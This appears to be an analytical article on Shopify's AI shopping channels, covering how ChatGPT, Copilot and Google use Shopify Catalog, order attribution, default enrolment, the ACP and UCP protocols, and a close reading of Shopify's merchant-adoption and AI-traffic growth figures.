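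At the launch of Instant Checkout, OpenAI had also named use of that feature as a factor in ranking merchants. The December page no longer lists it. In August, OpenAI still said on that page that ChatGPT selected product results "independently" and that OpenAI's partnerships did not influence them. OpenAI has since dropped that assurance, and in December it said there only that the results are not ads. The change doesn't show that partners now get better treatment, but merchants who suspect they do can no longer cite the assurance.

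The change is awkward for Shopify's merchants because, as Nichols reported in September, they can now also buy ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI says ads are separate from product results, so buying an ad shouldn't move the car seat up the list. Some other shopping apps mix ads with product results. Shopify lets approved developers add paid placements to Catalog's search results and earn a commission on the resulting sales.

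ChatGPT may rewrite the product's title, summarise reviews from public websites and add a label such as "Budget-friendly". OpenAI says these labels are not verified statements. If ChatGPT described the seat as a good fit for three across, the parent would still need to measure the car and check the width on the merchant's page. OpenAI tells shoppers to confirm the size, final price and return policy with the merchant before buying.

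### The order and the reporting page

When the parent decides to buy, the baby-goods shop's own website opens and the parent pays through its usual checkout. The order appears in the shop's Shopify admin, marked as coming from ChatGPT, and the shop sends the seat.

Shopify identifies an order's source mainly from information in the link the shopper followed. *About Catalogs* forbids developers to remove or change the tracking codes that Shopify puts in catalog links. ChatGPT's links also have their own tags. The motorcycle shop received three orders in July through links tagged as part of a product feed. An order on 24 August, after the feed traffic had stopped, had only a tag naming ChatGPT as the source, so the merchant concluded that the buyer had clicked an ordinary link in a web answer.

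The merchant counted all four as ChatGPT orders, so a total for ChatGPT can include orders that did not result from Catalog. It can also miss some that did. If the parent sees the car seat in ChatGPT and types the shop's address into a browser the next day, no tag connects the visit to the conversation.

On 11 May 2026, Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* announced a page where merchants can see their totals. The page compares AI channels, lists the searches for which a merchant's products rank, and recommends improvements to product data. According to Bily's *Shopify AI channels*, which summarises Shopify's documentation, Shopify reports each channel's sales, orders, visits to the online store and the conversion rate of those visits. Shopify doesn't yet provide these figures for headless stores, which use Shopify behind a website built with other software.

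The sales figure combines purchases made on the merchant's site by shoppers an assistant sent there with purchases made in the assistant's own checkout. For ChatGPT this makes no difference, because shoppers pay on the merchant's site. For an assistant with both kinds of purchase, a merchant can't tell from the total which kind accounts for more sales.

The search rankings are easier to misread, because they show where a product ranks in Catalog's results, which the assistant may reorder. Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* repeats Shopify's caution that the ranking is only a rough guide to what shoppers will see. The motorcycle shop ranked in the tool's top ten while it was missing entirely from ChatGPT's shopping results. A merchant can use the tool to learn that a listing is hard to find in Catalog, but not whether customers are seeing it in ChatGPT.

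### Eligibility and default enrolment

Most merchants take part without doing anything. To be eligible for Catalog, a product must have a price above zero and meet Shopify's rules on content, quality and safety, and the merchant must sell in a supported market. Klaviyo, a marketing-software company, says agentic storefronts also require visible terms of service, privacy and refund policies, and a checkout that lets customers buy without creating an account.

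For ChatGPT, the merchant can be based anywhere but has to sell to buyers in the United States. For example, a Canadian shop that ships car seats to Ohio qualifies.

Shopify's first announcement of agentic storefronts described "one quick setup" in the admin. The default is now a setting called "Allow Shopify to manage for me". According to Bily, this setting turns on every available AI channel, along with in-chat checkout where a channel supports it, and enrols the merchant in channels Shopify adds later. As Manic described, this is how eligible merchants' products reached Meta on the day that channel opened.

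A merchant who wants to decide case by case has to turn the setting off and manage each channel by hand. This is more work, but the merchant can then let an assistant use its product data and still require shoppers to pay on the merchant's own website. The default combines these two decisions.

Shopify's instructions for ChatGPT became clearer during 2026. In May, Shopify's guide said only that eligible merchants were discoverable there by default. By August, it said merchants could control whether Shopify shared "order data" with ChatGPT through Catalog. Shopify probably meant product data, since Catalog is a database of products and the Help Center describes the control as applying to product data.

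### What switching off ChatGPT removes

If the baby-goods shop turns off ChatGPT's access to Catalog, Shopify can take up to seven days to stop sharing the shop's products, according to Bily. ChatGPT then loses the structured record of the car seat, including its variants and regularly updated price and stock.

A shop that opts out may still appear in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says its shopping research feature reads product pages on public retail sites directly. Bily notes that opting out doesn't necessarily stop web crawling, in which software visits pages and stores what it finds. The motorcycle shop's August order shows that people can reach a shop through ChatGPT even when its products are missing from the shopping results, although that shop had not switched anything off. A shop that opts out because it dislikes what ChatGPT says about its products could end up with older and less accurate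 information there.

To keep ChatGPT from reading its pages, the shop would also have to block OpenAI's crawler, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. Even then, ChatGPT could recommend the same car seat from another seller.

The switch also doesn't affect AI agents that work in a shopper's own browser. McSaveney found no way in Shopify's documentation for merchants to turn off the tools that let these agents complete a checkout.

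According to Shopify's Help Center, the shop also cannot leave Shopify Catalog itself, and products cut off from one assistant remain there for other uses, such as search on the merchant's own website and in Shop, Shopify's shopping app. A merchant might not mind, since those uses serve its own customers too. But Shopify tells merchants on its marketing page that they "decide where product data is shared", which is true only of the channels that Shopify lets them switch off.

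### How Copilot and Google differ

If the parent had asked Microsoft's Copilot for the car seat, they might have paid without visiting the shop's website. Copilot, Google's Gemini app and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, all offer in-chat checkout for eligible Shopify merchants. If a merchant turns this checkout off for a channel, shoppers there go to the merchant's website to pay. ChatGPT doesn't have this setting because its shoppers already pay on the merchant's website.

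| | ChatGPT | Microsoft Copilot | Google's AI Mode and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the product data comes from | Shopify Catalog | Shopify Catalog | The merchant's existing Google sales channel in Shopify |
| Where the shopper pays | The merchant's website | Copilot, or the merchant's website if in-chat checkout is off or unavailable | Google, or the merchant's website if in-chat checkout is off or unavailable |
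| Which merchants can take part | Eligible merchants anywhere that sell to US buyers | Eligible merchants anywhere that sell to US buyers; fewer qualify for in-chat checkout | Eligible US merchants that sell to US buyers |
| What the merchant can switch off | Access to product data through Catalog | Access to product data through Catalog, and in-chat checkout | In-chat checkout |

Copilot and Google opened to stores more slowly than ChatGPT. Zectox (2026) reported that on 22 April ChatGPT was available to eligible stores while Copilot and Google were still in early access. By August, Shopify's guide said millions of merchants' products could appear in Copilot, but that Google's checkout was still limited to selected brands. eCommerce Fastlane reported that Google switched on its checkout for eligible US stores in September.

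For the baby-goods shop, in-chat checkout might win a sale from a parent who would have given up after landing on an unfamiliar website. But Zectox points out that a built-in checkout leaves less room for loyalty schemes, trust badges and suggested add-ons, so a shop that makes much of its profit on seat protectors and travel bags might reasonably turn it off.

### The two protocols

An assistant and a shop need a common format for product details, carts, payments and orders. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes the alternative, in which developers connect every assistant to every shop individually. Ten assistants and a thousand shops would need 10,000 connections. With a shared standard, each of the 1,010 participants only has to support it once.

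One of two such standards is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe published with Instant Checkout. At first, it dealt mainly with checkout. OpenAI let merchants keep their existing payment processor if it could accept ACP's payment tokens.

In March 2026, as it withdrew Instant Checkout, OpenAI extended ACP to cover the steps before checkout. Merchants can now use it to send ChatGPT their product data and promotions, either directly or through companies such as Salesforce and Stripe. Target, Wayfair and other large retailers were already doing so when OpenAI announced the change. TechInformed noted that OpenAI's update presented ACP mainly as a standard for discovery, product catalogs and promotions.

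Shopify and Google wrote the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers a sale from product search through the cart and checkout to updates after the order. According to Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP*, an agent can fill a cart and hand the shopper over to the merchant to pay. Agents that Shopify trusts more can complete the checkout themselves.

UCP has the longer list of supporters. Shopify's guide names Amazon, American Express, Etsy, Mastercard, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Stripe, Target, Walmart and Visa. gentic.news reported that Google, Etsy, Target and Wayfair were founding members of the protocol's technical council after its announcement on 11 January 2026, and that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined in April.

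The list is weak evidence of use, because a large company can support both protocols with little effort and without committing to either. Stripe helped write ACP and also supports UCP, while Target and Wayfair send data to ChatGPT through ACP and were among the first members of UCP's council. Rijo reported that just 26 sites had adopted UCP by early September. That count presumably leaves out Shopify's merchants, because Shopify provides a UCP connection for their stores. If so, almost all the shops with a UCP connection were still Shopify stores.

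OpenAI isn't among the supporters that Shopify names, but it still receives Shopify's product data. Catalog organises the car seat's record according to UCP, and OpenAI uses ACP as its general standard for bringing product data into ChatGPT. The parent then pays on an ordinary website, which needs neither protocol. In Copilot, UCP also handles the checkout, so a fault in the protocol could stop the parent from finding the seat or paying for it.

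### The Agentic plan

The car seat's manufacturer might run its website on software from SAP or another supplier. Shopify's Agentic plan lets such companies add products to Shopify Catalog and reach the same AI channels without moving their website. They can start with part of their range and keep their existing systems for stock and orders. According to The Paypers, companies that want to appear in Google's assistants must also link their account with Google Merchant Center, where retailers manage their Google listings.

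The plan has no monthly fee. Shopify charges its standard payment rates when a product sells through its checkout, for instance in Copilot. But ChatGPT sales go through the manufacturer's existing processor, so Shopify would collect neither a subscription nor a processing fee when the manufacturer sold a car seat there.

A company on the Agentic plan may still become a paying Shopify subscriber. Shopify's *Online store access with the Agentic plan* explains that the company can build a Shopify online store with the product details and policies it has already entered, but must choose a paid subscription to publish it. Until then, its product links in AI assistants continue to lead to its existing website.

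## Adoption: how many merchants sold through ChatGPT

On 3 March 2026, Harley Finkelstein told investors that about a dozen merchants were using Shopify's technology to sell through AI assistants. Three weeks later, Shopify said that millions of merchants could sell in AI chats. Both statements can be true, because the first figure is for merchants using the technology and the second is for merchants able to sell this way.

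A merchant could be counted in both of the large figures without ever having sold anything through ChatGPT. For example, a hypothetical candle shop on Shopify may have been one of the million or so merchants to whom OpenAI promised access to Instant Checkout in September 2025. In March 2026, ChatGPT became able to find the shop's candles through Shopify Catalog. But OpenAI never connected the shop to in-chat checkout, and the shop may never have sold a candle to anyone who came from ChatGPT.

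Each published figure counts one of four groups of merchants: those promised access, those whose products an assistant can find, those connected to in-chat checkout, or those who have made a sale.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over a million | Merchants promised access to Instant Checkout |
| About February 2026 | About 30 | Merchants connected to in-chat checkout in ChatGPT |
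| 3 March 2026 | About a dozen | Merchants connected to in-chat checkout, across several assistants |
| 3 March 2026 | Thousands more within weeks | A forecast of merchants "live" on AI applications |
| 24 March 2026 | Thousands | Merchants active on Copilot, most likely meaning connected to its in-chat checkout |
| 24 March 2026 | Millions | Merchants whose products ChatGPT can find |
| None published | Unknown | Merchants who have made a sale through ChatGPT |

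### The dozen and the thirty

Finkelstein spoke at the Morgan Stanley conference the day before Walmart's Daniel Danker appeared there. Quartr's *Shopify (SHOP) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026), which draws on the transcript, describes Shopify's AI selling products as live, "with initial adoption by a dozen merchants". Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* says these merchants were selling through tools including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The dozen was therefore a total for all of Shopify's AI channels, and neither account splits it by assistant, so the number selling in ChatGPT could have been smaller.

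He almost certainly meant merchants connected to in-chat checkout, because far more than a dozen must already have made sales through ordinary links. Kurt Elster, whose agency Ethercycle runs Shopify stores for clients, told Sagan that visits from ChatGPT had been arriving for a little over a year and had led to sales. Shopify's figures for growth in AI orders start in January 2025, ten months before its first merchants tried the new tools, so the early orders must have come through other routes.

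Shopify supplied the systems merchants needed to sell through ChatGPT, from payments to order records. Yet some reports implied that only a dozen merchants were selling there because the rest had chosen not to. Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on "Buy in ChatGPT"* described the dozen as the only sellers who had "integrated the necessary plumbing", as if the others had put off a technical job.

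Shopify gave Forrester the figure of 30 about a month before the conference, as "closer to 30 and climbing". Claw Times cites Forrester analyst Emily Pfeiffer as saying that roughly 30 Shopify merchants were available through Instant Checkout, which would make it a count for ChatGPT alone.

The February figure for one assistant is more than twice the March figure for all of them, even though the number was supposed to be rising. Some merchants may have left as OpenAI prepared to withdraw the feature, or Finkelstein may have counted only those with recent orders. It is probably more likely that he repeated an outdated number on stage.

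Either figure is tiny, even allowing for the size of the brands involved. According to Digital Commerce 360, 118 of North America's 2,000 largest online retailers use Shopify, and their combined web sales in 2025 were about $10.5 billion. Quartr puts the gross merchandise volume (GMV) of all Shopify merchants at about $380 billion. Even if OpenAI had connected all 118 retailers, in-chat checkout would have reached merchants responsible for less than 3% of that total.

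Shopify had encouraged higher expectations. On 11 January, its post *The agentic commerce platform* (2026) said that the company "now enables native commerce at scale across all major AI channels", although it also said that shopping on Google was still "rolling out soon". Seven weeks later, a dozen merchants were selling through ChatGPT. By 12 March, Modern Retail, relaying details from Shopify, was calling the ChatGPT arrangement a pilot. Thirty merchants is a normal size for a pilot, but too few to count as commerce at scale.

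### How a dozen became millions

Shopify's chief financial officer, Jeff Hoffmeister, forecast "thousands more" at the same conference, according to Reuters' *Shopify President Says Agentic Commerce Has The Opportunity To Increase E-Commerce's Total*. According to Quartr's summary, the total would rise from a dozen to thousands and then to millions "within a year or two".

When Shopify opened the ChatGPT channel on 24 March, it also said that thousands of merchants were already active on Microsoft's Copilot, The Paypers reported. MEXC's *Shopify (SHOP) Stock Jumps as Merchants Can Now Sell Inside ChatGPT* (2026) described the same merchants as "already selling through Copilot", which suggests that each had made a sale.

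Based on Microsoft's own pages, an "active" merchant was most likely just one whose checkout Microsoft had switched on. Microsoft told Shopify merchants that it would enrol them in Copilot Checkout automatically after an opt-out period, and it limited eligibility to English-language merchants who sell to US buyers. Even by this definition, far more Shopify merchants were on Copilot's in-chat checkout than were ever on ChatGPT's, but this doesn't show how many of them received an order.

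These merchants are also hard to reconcile with Finkelstein's count of a dozen, which supposedly included merchants on Copilot. Microsoft may have enrolled nearly all of them in the three weeks after the conference, as Hoffmeister's forecast would suggest, or Finkelstein may have left out merchants who were on Copilot only by default.

The millions of merchants were added in those same three weeks, much sooner than "a year or two", because ChatGPT now needed only a merchant's product data, not a connection to a checkout in the chat. The dozen and the millions can't be read as growth on a single measure, since the dozen were merchants who could take payment in a chat and the millions were merchants whose products could appear in one.

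Default enrolment is the other reason to be careful with the figure of millions. That total includes merchants who never opened Shopify's email as well as those who rewrote their product descriptions. It shows how widely Shopify made the channel available, but not how many merchants wanted it.

We could learn a little more from the share of merchants who opted out, but Shopify hasn't published it. A high rate would be more informative than a low one, because the channel costs nothing extra, sales happen on the merchant's own site, and many people never change default settings.

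In his launch message on LinkedIn, Finkelstein wrote that merchants who acted quickly would gain "a real edge", but in the accompanying video he promised that products would become "shoppable by default". If Shopify enrols every merchant, enrolment doesn't give any of them an advantage over the others. He may have meant that merchants should improve their product data, which could well help. A count of merchants who had done so would be decent evidence of adoption.

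"Millions" may overstate even how many merchants' products were available in ChatGPT, since it could include shops like the motorcycle-parts seller, whose products were in Catalog but missing from ChatGPT's shopping results. Shopify also uses "millions" to describe its entire customer base, as Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026) noted, so the word doesn't show how many merchants the eligibility rules left out.

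### Closed doors or weak demand

Finkelstein said there were only a dozen merchants because the AI companies weren't ready, though Shopify was. Shopify was waiting for their applications to "continue opening the doors". As the company's president, he had an incentive to tell investors this, but there is good evidence for it.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*, summarising The Information, reports that OpenAI had to bring in each active retailer individually, so adding a million merchants would have taken a very long time. It also cites The Information for the claim that in February OpenAI still had no system for collecting and remitting state sales taxes. That is a better source than The Keyword gave, but the claim still doesn't fit a design in which merchants handled the tax themselves.

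The most useful comparison is Copilot, where thousands of Shopify merchants had in-chat checkout once Microsoft enrolled them by default, with no sign that they had needed persuading. Merchants' reluctance can't explain why only a dozen or thirty had checkout in ChatGPT, because most never got the chance to refuse it, whatever they thought of the 4% fee.

The rival explanation is that hardly anyone wanted to buy in the chat, as The Information's source suggested. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the buy button's conversion rate at under 1%, against an industry average of 3–4%. As with Walmart's figures, the two rates may not cover the same kind of shopper. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Sagan that AI shopping was "more in the discovery phase right now than the transaction phase".

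But shoppers' indifference doesn't directly reduce the number of connected merchants, because a shop with no orders is still connected. Weak demand could have kept the number down only if OpenAI saw few purchases and decided that adding more shops one by one wasn't worth the trouble. In that case, merchants couldn't get in, as Finkelstein said, and weak demand was the reason, as the sceptics said. The Information reported within two days of his remark that OpenAI was scaling the feature back, which fits this explanation.

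Low sales may have been partly a result of the short list of shops, as well as a cause of it, since people can't buy much in a chat where only a few brands sell.

Etsy's order numbers, which it hasn't released, would help most in separating the two explanations. OpenAI opened Instant Checkout to Etsy's US sellers on the first day, so shoppers had plenty to choose from for about five months. If they bought very little from Etsy, a shortage of shops wasn't the main problem. If Etsy's orders were strong relative to the number of people who saw its products, Finkelstein's case would look much stronger. Walmart's rough comparison favours the demand explanation.

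OpenAI's records could settle most of the remaining questions. A long queue of merchants asking to join would support Finkelstein's account, especially if OpenAI's engineers were struggling to connect them before any sales results came in. Evidence that OpenAI could have added thousands of shops but stopped after seeing the first thirty shops' orders would weaken it.

Copilot's results since March would be another test of whether limited access held back sales, because its in-chat checkout has been open to thousands of merchants. If most of them have never had an order through it, the obstacle was something other than access.

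The evidence so far suggests that Finkelstein's explanation accounts well for the number of merchants, which OpenAI controlled, but that weak demand better explains why OpenAI gave up on raising that number.

### The missing count

Shopify does not appear to have published how many merchants have received at least one order from ChatGPT, or from AI assistants in general. It has been able to count them since at least May 2026, when its admin began showing merchants their orders from each AI channel.

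Shopify (2026) again described availability on its second-quarter earnings call. Finkelstein said every merchant was "UCP-ready", meaning software agents could shop in the merchant's store through the Universal Commerce Protocol. He also said agentic commerce volume was "still small relative to our massive GMV".

In April, Ken Wong, an analyst at the brokerage Oppenheimer, told Sagan that opening the technology to more merchants wouldn't do much for Shopify's bottom line right away. He said Shopify's management had recently told him something similar.

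A count of merchants with at least one order would be more useful than "millions", but the motorcycle-parts shop, which traced four orders to ChatGPT in July and August, would count the same as a shop with four thousand. To judge whether the channel matters to an ordinary merchant, readers would also need to know how many orders the typical shop received.

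## AI-driven traffic and the eightfold rise

On Shopify's earnings call on 5 May 2026, Finkelstein told investors that "AI-driven traffic to Shopify stores has grown 8x year over year" and that orders from AI-powered searches had risen nearly 13 times. Digital Commerce 360 reported the remarks, and BetaKit's *Shopify posts strong Q1 revenue growth* gave the same two figures. Both increases are from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

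Finkelstein didn't say how many visits or orders there were. An eightfold rise between early 2025 and early 2026 could mean that AI assistants went from sending Shopify's merchants 100,000 visits to sending 800,000, or from 10 million to 80 million. Only the second increase would matter much to a company of Shopify's size.

### What Shopify counts

Shopify does not appear to have published a definition of "AI-driven traffic" or of an order from an "AI-powered search". Its executives also refer to "AI-referred" visits and "AI-attributed" orders, apparently meaning the same things. The figures combine all AI channels. Merchants have been able to see their own results for each channel since May, so Shopify could presumably calculate ChatGPT's share, but it hasn't released it.

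Without a definition, it's unclear whether a click from one of Google's AI-written answers counts as AI traffic or as ordinary search. It's also unclear whether the order figure includes purchases made in Copilot's own checkout, where the shopper never visits the merchant's site. If it does, those purchases explain some of the gap between the eightfold rise in traffic and the 13-fold rise in orders.

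Some AI-driven visits may come from AI agents rather than people. Commercetools, which also supplies software to online retailers, said that AI shopping traffic on its platform quadrupled in the week of Black Friday 2026. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) explained that most of this traffic came from personal AI agents and that the company was comparing one month with the month before. Shopify's early figures probably consist almost entirely of people who clicked on links, since Finkelstein said that shoppers first experimented with letting agents buy for them in the third quarter of 2026. But an agent might open 20 product pages for a shopper who would have opened two, so traffic could now grow quickly even if the number of shoppers doesn't.

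Some of the eightfold rise also comes from growth in the number of shops. Jeff Hoffmeister, Shopify's chief financial officer, said that new merchants contributed about half of the quarter's growth in sales, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drove Orders on Shopify Up 13 Times in Q1*. If those merchants received AI visits in proportion to their sales, traffic to the older shops still grew about sevenfold.

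### How little the ChatGPT channel could have added

The new ChatGPT channel opened on 24 March, so it covered only 8 of the quarter's 90 days. A listener could easily have credited the rise to it, because just before giving the two figures, Finkelstein told investors that Shopify was the only platform that let merchants sell inside ChatGPT, Copilot and Google from one system.

If AI traffic had run at seven times its 2025 level for the first 82 days of the quarter, it would have had to run at about 18 times the 2025 level for the last eight days to bring the quarter's average up to eight times. Traffic would have had to more than double overnight. No one reported such a jump, and a week after the launch Sagan's headline was that not much had happened.

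Nearly all of the rise therefore came from other sources, such as the ordinary links chatbots had been showing for more than a year. Shopify's product data may have helped in assistants that could already use it. The eightfold figure is good evidence that more people were reaching shops through AI, but it provides almost no evidence about the ChatGPT channel Shopify had just opened.

AI-driven traffic seems to have grown by a similar amount at other online shops. Nichols (2026), in *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales*, cites an estimate from the marketing company Yotpo that AI-referred traffic to e-commerce sites grew by more than 750% year over year in 2026, to about 8.5 times the earlier level. Yotpo may not have counted visits as Shopify does, but its estimate does not suggest that Shopify's merchants did unusually well.

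### The growth figures and their baselines

Shopify has given a growth figure for AI orders on every earnings call since November 2025, and a figure for AI traffic on all but one of those calls. The first two figures, in PYMNTS's *Shopify President*, measured growth "since January" 2025. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Credits AI for 34% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026* (2026) and Digital Commerce 360 reported the second- and third-quarter figures, which are year over year. The latest figures are also year over year and cover the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. They appear in 东方财富网's *Shopify：2026年黑五网一大促商家销售额181亿美元 同比增长24%* (2026), a Chinese report on Shopify's regulatory filing.

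| Announced | Period measured | AI-driven traffic | AI-attributed orders | Baseline | Growth in GMV over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Not stated, probably autumn 2025 | 7 times | 11 times | January 2025 | 32% |
| February 2026 | Not stated, probably around the new year | Not given | 15 times | January 2025, or a year earlier | 31% |
| May 2026 | January to March 2026 | 8 times | Nearly 13 times | January to March 2025 | 35% |
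| August 2026 | April to June 2026 | 3 times | 3 times | April to June 2025 | 32% |
| November 2026 | July to September 2026 | 2.6 times | 3.3 times | July to September 2025 | 29% |
| December 2026 | 27 to 30 November 2026 | 5.8 times | 6.6 times | Same weekend in 2025 | 24% |

For the first two rows, the last column gives growth in the most recent full quarter before the announcement.

Accounts of February's earnings call differ on the baseline. Sagan reported that orders had grown 15-fold since January 2025, while Modern Retail's *Why Shopify believes ‘no one is better positioned to lead’* (2026) gives the period as "over the past year". Sagan's version fits the other figures well. Orders were at 11 times their January level in the autumn, so 15 times a few months later is about what one would expect, and it is close to the 13 times Shopify reported for the first quarter.

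Comparing with January makes the November 2025 figures look slightly stronger, because people buy less just after Christmas. But Shopify's total sales in the third quarter of 2025 were only about 1.2 times those in the first, so seasonal buying can explain little of the sevenfold rise. A bigger reason the rise looks so large is that AI traffic was tiny in January 2025.

### Why eight became three

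Traffic growth fell from 8 times in the May announcement to 3 times in the August one, probably because traffic had already grown a lot by the spring of 2025, so the second-quarter comparison started from a higher base. A loss of interest among shoppers is a less likely explanation.

AI traffic in the first quarter of 2026 was eight times its level in the first quarter of 2025. Shopify said traffic in the second quarter of 2026 was three times its level a year earlier. If traffic didn't fall between the first and second quarters of 2026, it must have grown by a factor of at least 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7, between the first and second quarters of 2025.

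AI traffic must have grown by a factor of at least 2.7 between the first and second quarters of 2025. The same calculation for orders gives 13 ÷ 3, or a factor of at least 4.3. Shopify rounds its figures, so the minimum for traffic could be lower. If the true multiples were 7.5 and 3.5, it would be a little over 2.

The calculation works only if visits didn't fall between the first and second quarters of 2026. That seems a safe assumption, because total sales through Shopify rose from $101 billion to $116 billion and the ChatGPT channel was open throughout the second quarter. The calculation also depends on Shopify counting visits the same way both times. Shopify introduced merchants' channel reports between the two announcements and hasn't said whether this changed its own totals.

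A smaller multiple can also come with a larger increase in visits. With January 2025 traffic set at 1, traffic that autumn was 7, based on Finkelstein's November 2025 figure. If it then grew 2.6 times over the following year, it reached about 18 in the third quarter of 2026. That is an increase of 11, compared with 7 for the rise from 1 to 8. Orders, indexed the same way, went from 11 to about 36, an increase of 25, compared with 12 for the thirteenfold rise.

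These calculations treat January 2025 as typical of its quarter, which probably understates the first-quarter increase a little. They also treat the level of 7 as the average for July to September 2025. Finkelstein gave that figure on 4 November and may have meant the most recent week or month, in which case the quarterly average was lower. If January was typical, the third-quarter increase in traffic is still larger than the first-quarter increase as long as that average was above about 4.4. If Shopify's figures are roughly right, AI assistants were adding visits faster in the autumn of 2026 than when Finkelstein announced the eightfold rise.

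### The near-zero base

In April 2026, a month before the eightfold figure appeared, Morningstar analyst Dan Romanoff told Sagan that the fifteenfold rise in orders lacked context. He said orders had started from effectively zero, so almost any growth would look good.

The series supports Romanoff's point that the base was small, since traffic that more than doubles from one quarter to the next, and orders that quadruple, usually start from very low levels. The eightfold and thirteenfold figures both use the first quarter of 2025 as their baseline, so they are the least informative of the year-over-year figures.

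The objection about a low starting base is weaker for the later figures. By the third quarter of 2025, AI traffic was several times its January level, and it still grew 2.6 times in the following year. But Romanoff's complaint about context applies to every figure in the table, because traffic that grew eighteenfold can still be small if it started very small.

On its August earnings call, Shopify said that traditional search accounted for about a third of all visits to its merchants' stores and had grown 1.3 times in two years. That is far less than the eightfold rise in AI-driven traffic, but it could represent more additional visits. If search now brings 33 of every 100 visits, it brought the equivalent of about 25 two years ago, a gain of nearly 8. AI assistants would have to account for almost 8% of all visits today to have added as many, even if they had started from nothing.

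### How large AI-attributed sales might be

Shopify has not published the share of its sales that comes from AI channels. In August, Finkelstein conceded that the volume was small compared with Shopify's total sales. According to *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026), the company said in November that AI orders had grown from a small base, which it did not quantify. Rick Watson, who runs the consultancy RMW Commerce, had told Modern Retail in February that the numbers were "still very small" and that brands weren't yet willing to pay extra for AI selling tools.

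Shopify reported that Shop Pay processed $35 billion in the same quarter as the eightfold rise, but it gave no dollar figure for the rise itself. It probably left one out because it thought the amount would disappoint people.

Two hypothetical starting shares show how little we can infer from the eightfold figure. Shopify's merchants sold about $74.7 billion of goods in the first quarter of 2025 and $100.7 billion a year later. Both examples assume that AI-attributed sales grew eightfold, as traffic did.

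| | If AI began at 0.01% of sales | If AI began at 0.5% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed sales, first quarter of 2025 | $7.5 million | $374 million |
| AI-attributed sales, first quarter of 2026 | $60 million | $3.0 billion |
| Share of all sales, first quarter of 2026 | 0.06% | 3.0% |
| Part of the year's growth in sales | 0.2% | 10% |

In the first case, investors would hardly notice if Shopify lost every AI channel. In the second, AI is a useful source of sales, but nine-tenths of the growth comes from elsewhere. Using the thirteenfold rise in orders instead would raise the final shares to about 0.1% and 5%. Shopify could reasonably call any of these shares small.

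Shopify's GMV includes sales in physical shops and wholesale orders between businesses, where chatbots probably play less of a role, so AI's share of GMV would be somewhat lower than its share of merchants' online sales to consumers. AI's share of orders would also understate its share of sales. *Shopify says AI-referred sessions convert 80% better* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the average AI-referred order was worth 14% more than orders from other channels in the second quarter of 2026. If AI brought 1% of orders, it would bring about 1.14% of sales.

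The consultancy Bain estimates that agentic purchases make up 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026). This is the closest published figure to a share for Shopify itself. If Shopify's merchants matched that average, AI would have brought them about $240 million of the $119 billion they sold in the third quarter of 2026.

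That size is plausible, but Bain's estimate doesn't match Shopify's data well. If 0.4% of transactions bring in 0.2% of the money, the average agentic purchase is worth half as much as other purchases. Shopify's AI orders, however, are worth more than its other orders. Bain may be counting only purchases that an assistant handled from start to finish, and leaving out the far more common ones where someone clicks a link and pays on the shop's website. In that case, Shopify's share could be well above 0.2%.

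### What AI did for total growth

Some news reports gave AI much more credit than these numbers justify. PYMNTS wrote that the eightfold and thirteenfold rises "drove" Shopify's strongest quarterly revenue growth in over four years. A Retail TouchPoints headline said Shopify credited AI for its 34% revenue growth in the second quarter. But on the call for that quarter, Hoffmeister said that any lift from AI would be "upside to our underlying growth story".

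Rijo noted that GMV, adjusted for exchange rates, rose 30% in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Over the same quarters, growth in AI traffic went from 8 times to 3 and then to 2.6. The absolute increase in AI traffic was probably still larger in the third quarter than in the first, yet sales growth did not change. The simpler explanation is that AI contributed little to that growth, though other parts of the business could have slowed just enough to hide a large contribution.

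Shopify also had many other reasons to grow. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale sales rose 80%, sales in Europe 48% and sales in physical shops 33%.

### Black Friday 2026

The Black Friday weekend figures were a surprise after two quarters of roughly threefold growth. AI channels sent merchants 5.8 times as many visits and 6.6 times as many orders as on the same weekend in 2025. Total sales rose 24%, to $18.1 billion.

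These weekend figures are harder to dismiss than the first-quarter figures because they compare the same four days of the shopping calendar, and AI traffic had already risen about sevenfold from January by the 2025 weekend. By November 2026, merchants had more ways to reach shoppers, including ads in ChatGPT, Google's in-chat checkout and the new Meta channel, which probably explain part of the increase. Shopify hasn't said whether it counted the same list of AI channels in both years.

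AI may also have played an unusually small part in the 2025 weekend. People hunting for discounts often go straight to shops they already know, and few would have thought to ask a chatbot. A low starting point would produce a large multiple, as it did for the first quarter. Shopify could settle this by publishing AI's share of orders for both weekends.

Nichols's article on the weekend suggested that an uptick in sales for Shopify and its merchants was due to AI. The weekend's total sales were $3.5 billion higher than Shopify's 2025 figure of $14.6 billion. If AI-attributed sales grew 6.6-fold, as orders did, they would have had to reach nearly 23% of the weekend's total to account for the whole increase, which is inconsistent with what Shopify says about their size. To account for a tenth of the increase, they would have had to reach about 2.3%, which is possible. Even this calculation counts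 every sale that followed a visit from a chatbot as due to AI, including sales to people who would have bought anyway.

The same article printed the two multiples as increases of 5.8% and 6.6%. Those percentages would mean that AI channels grew more slowly than total sales, when they actually grew faster.

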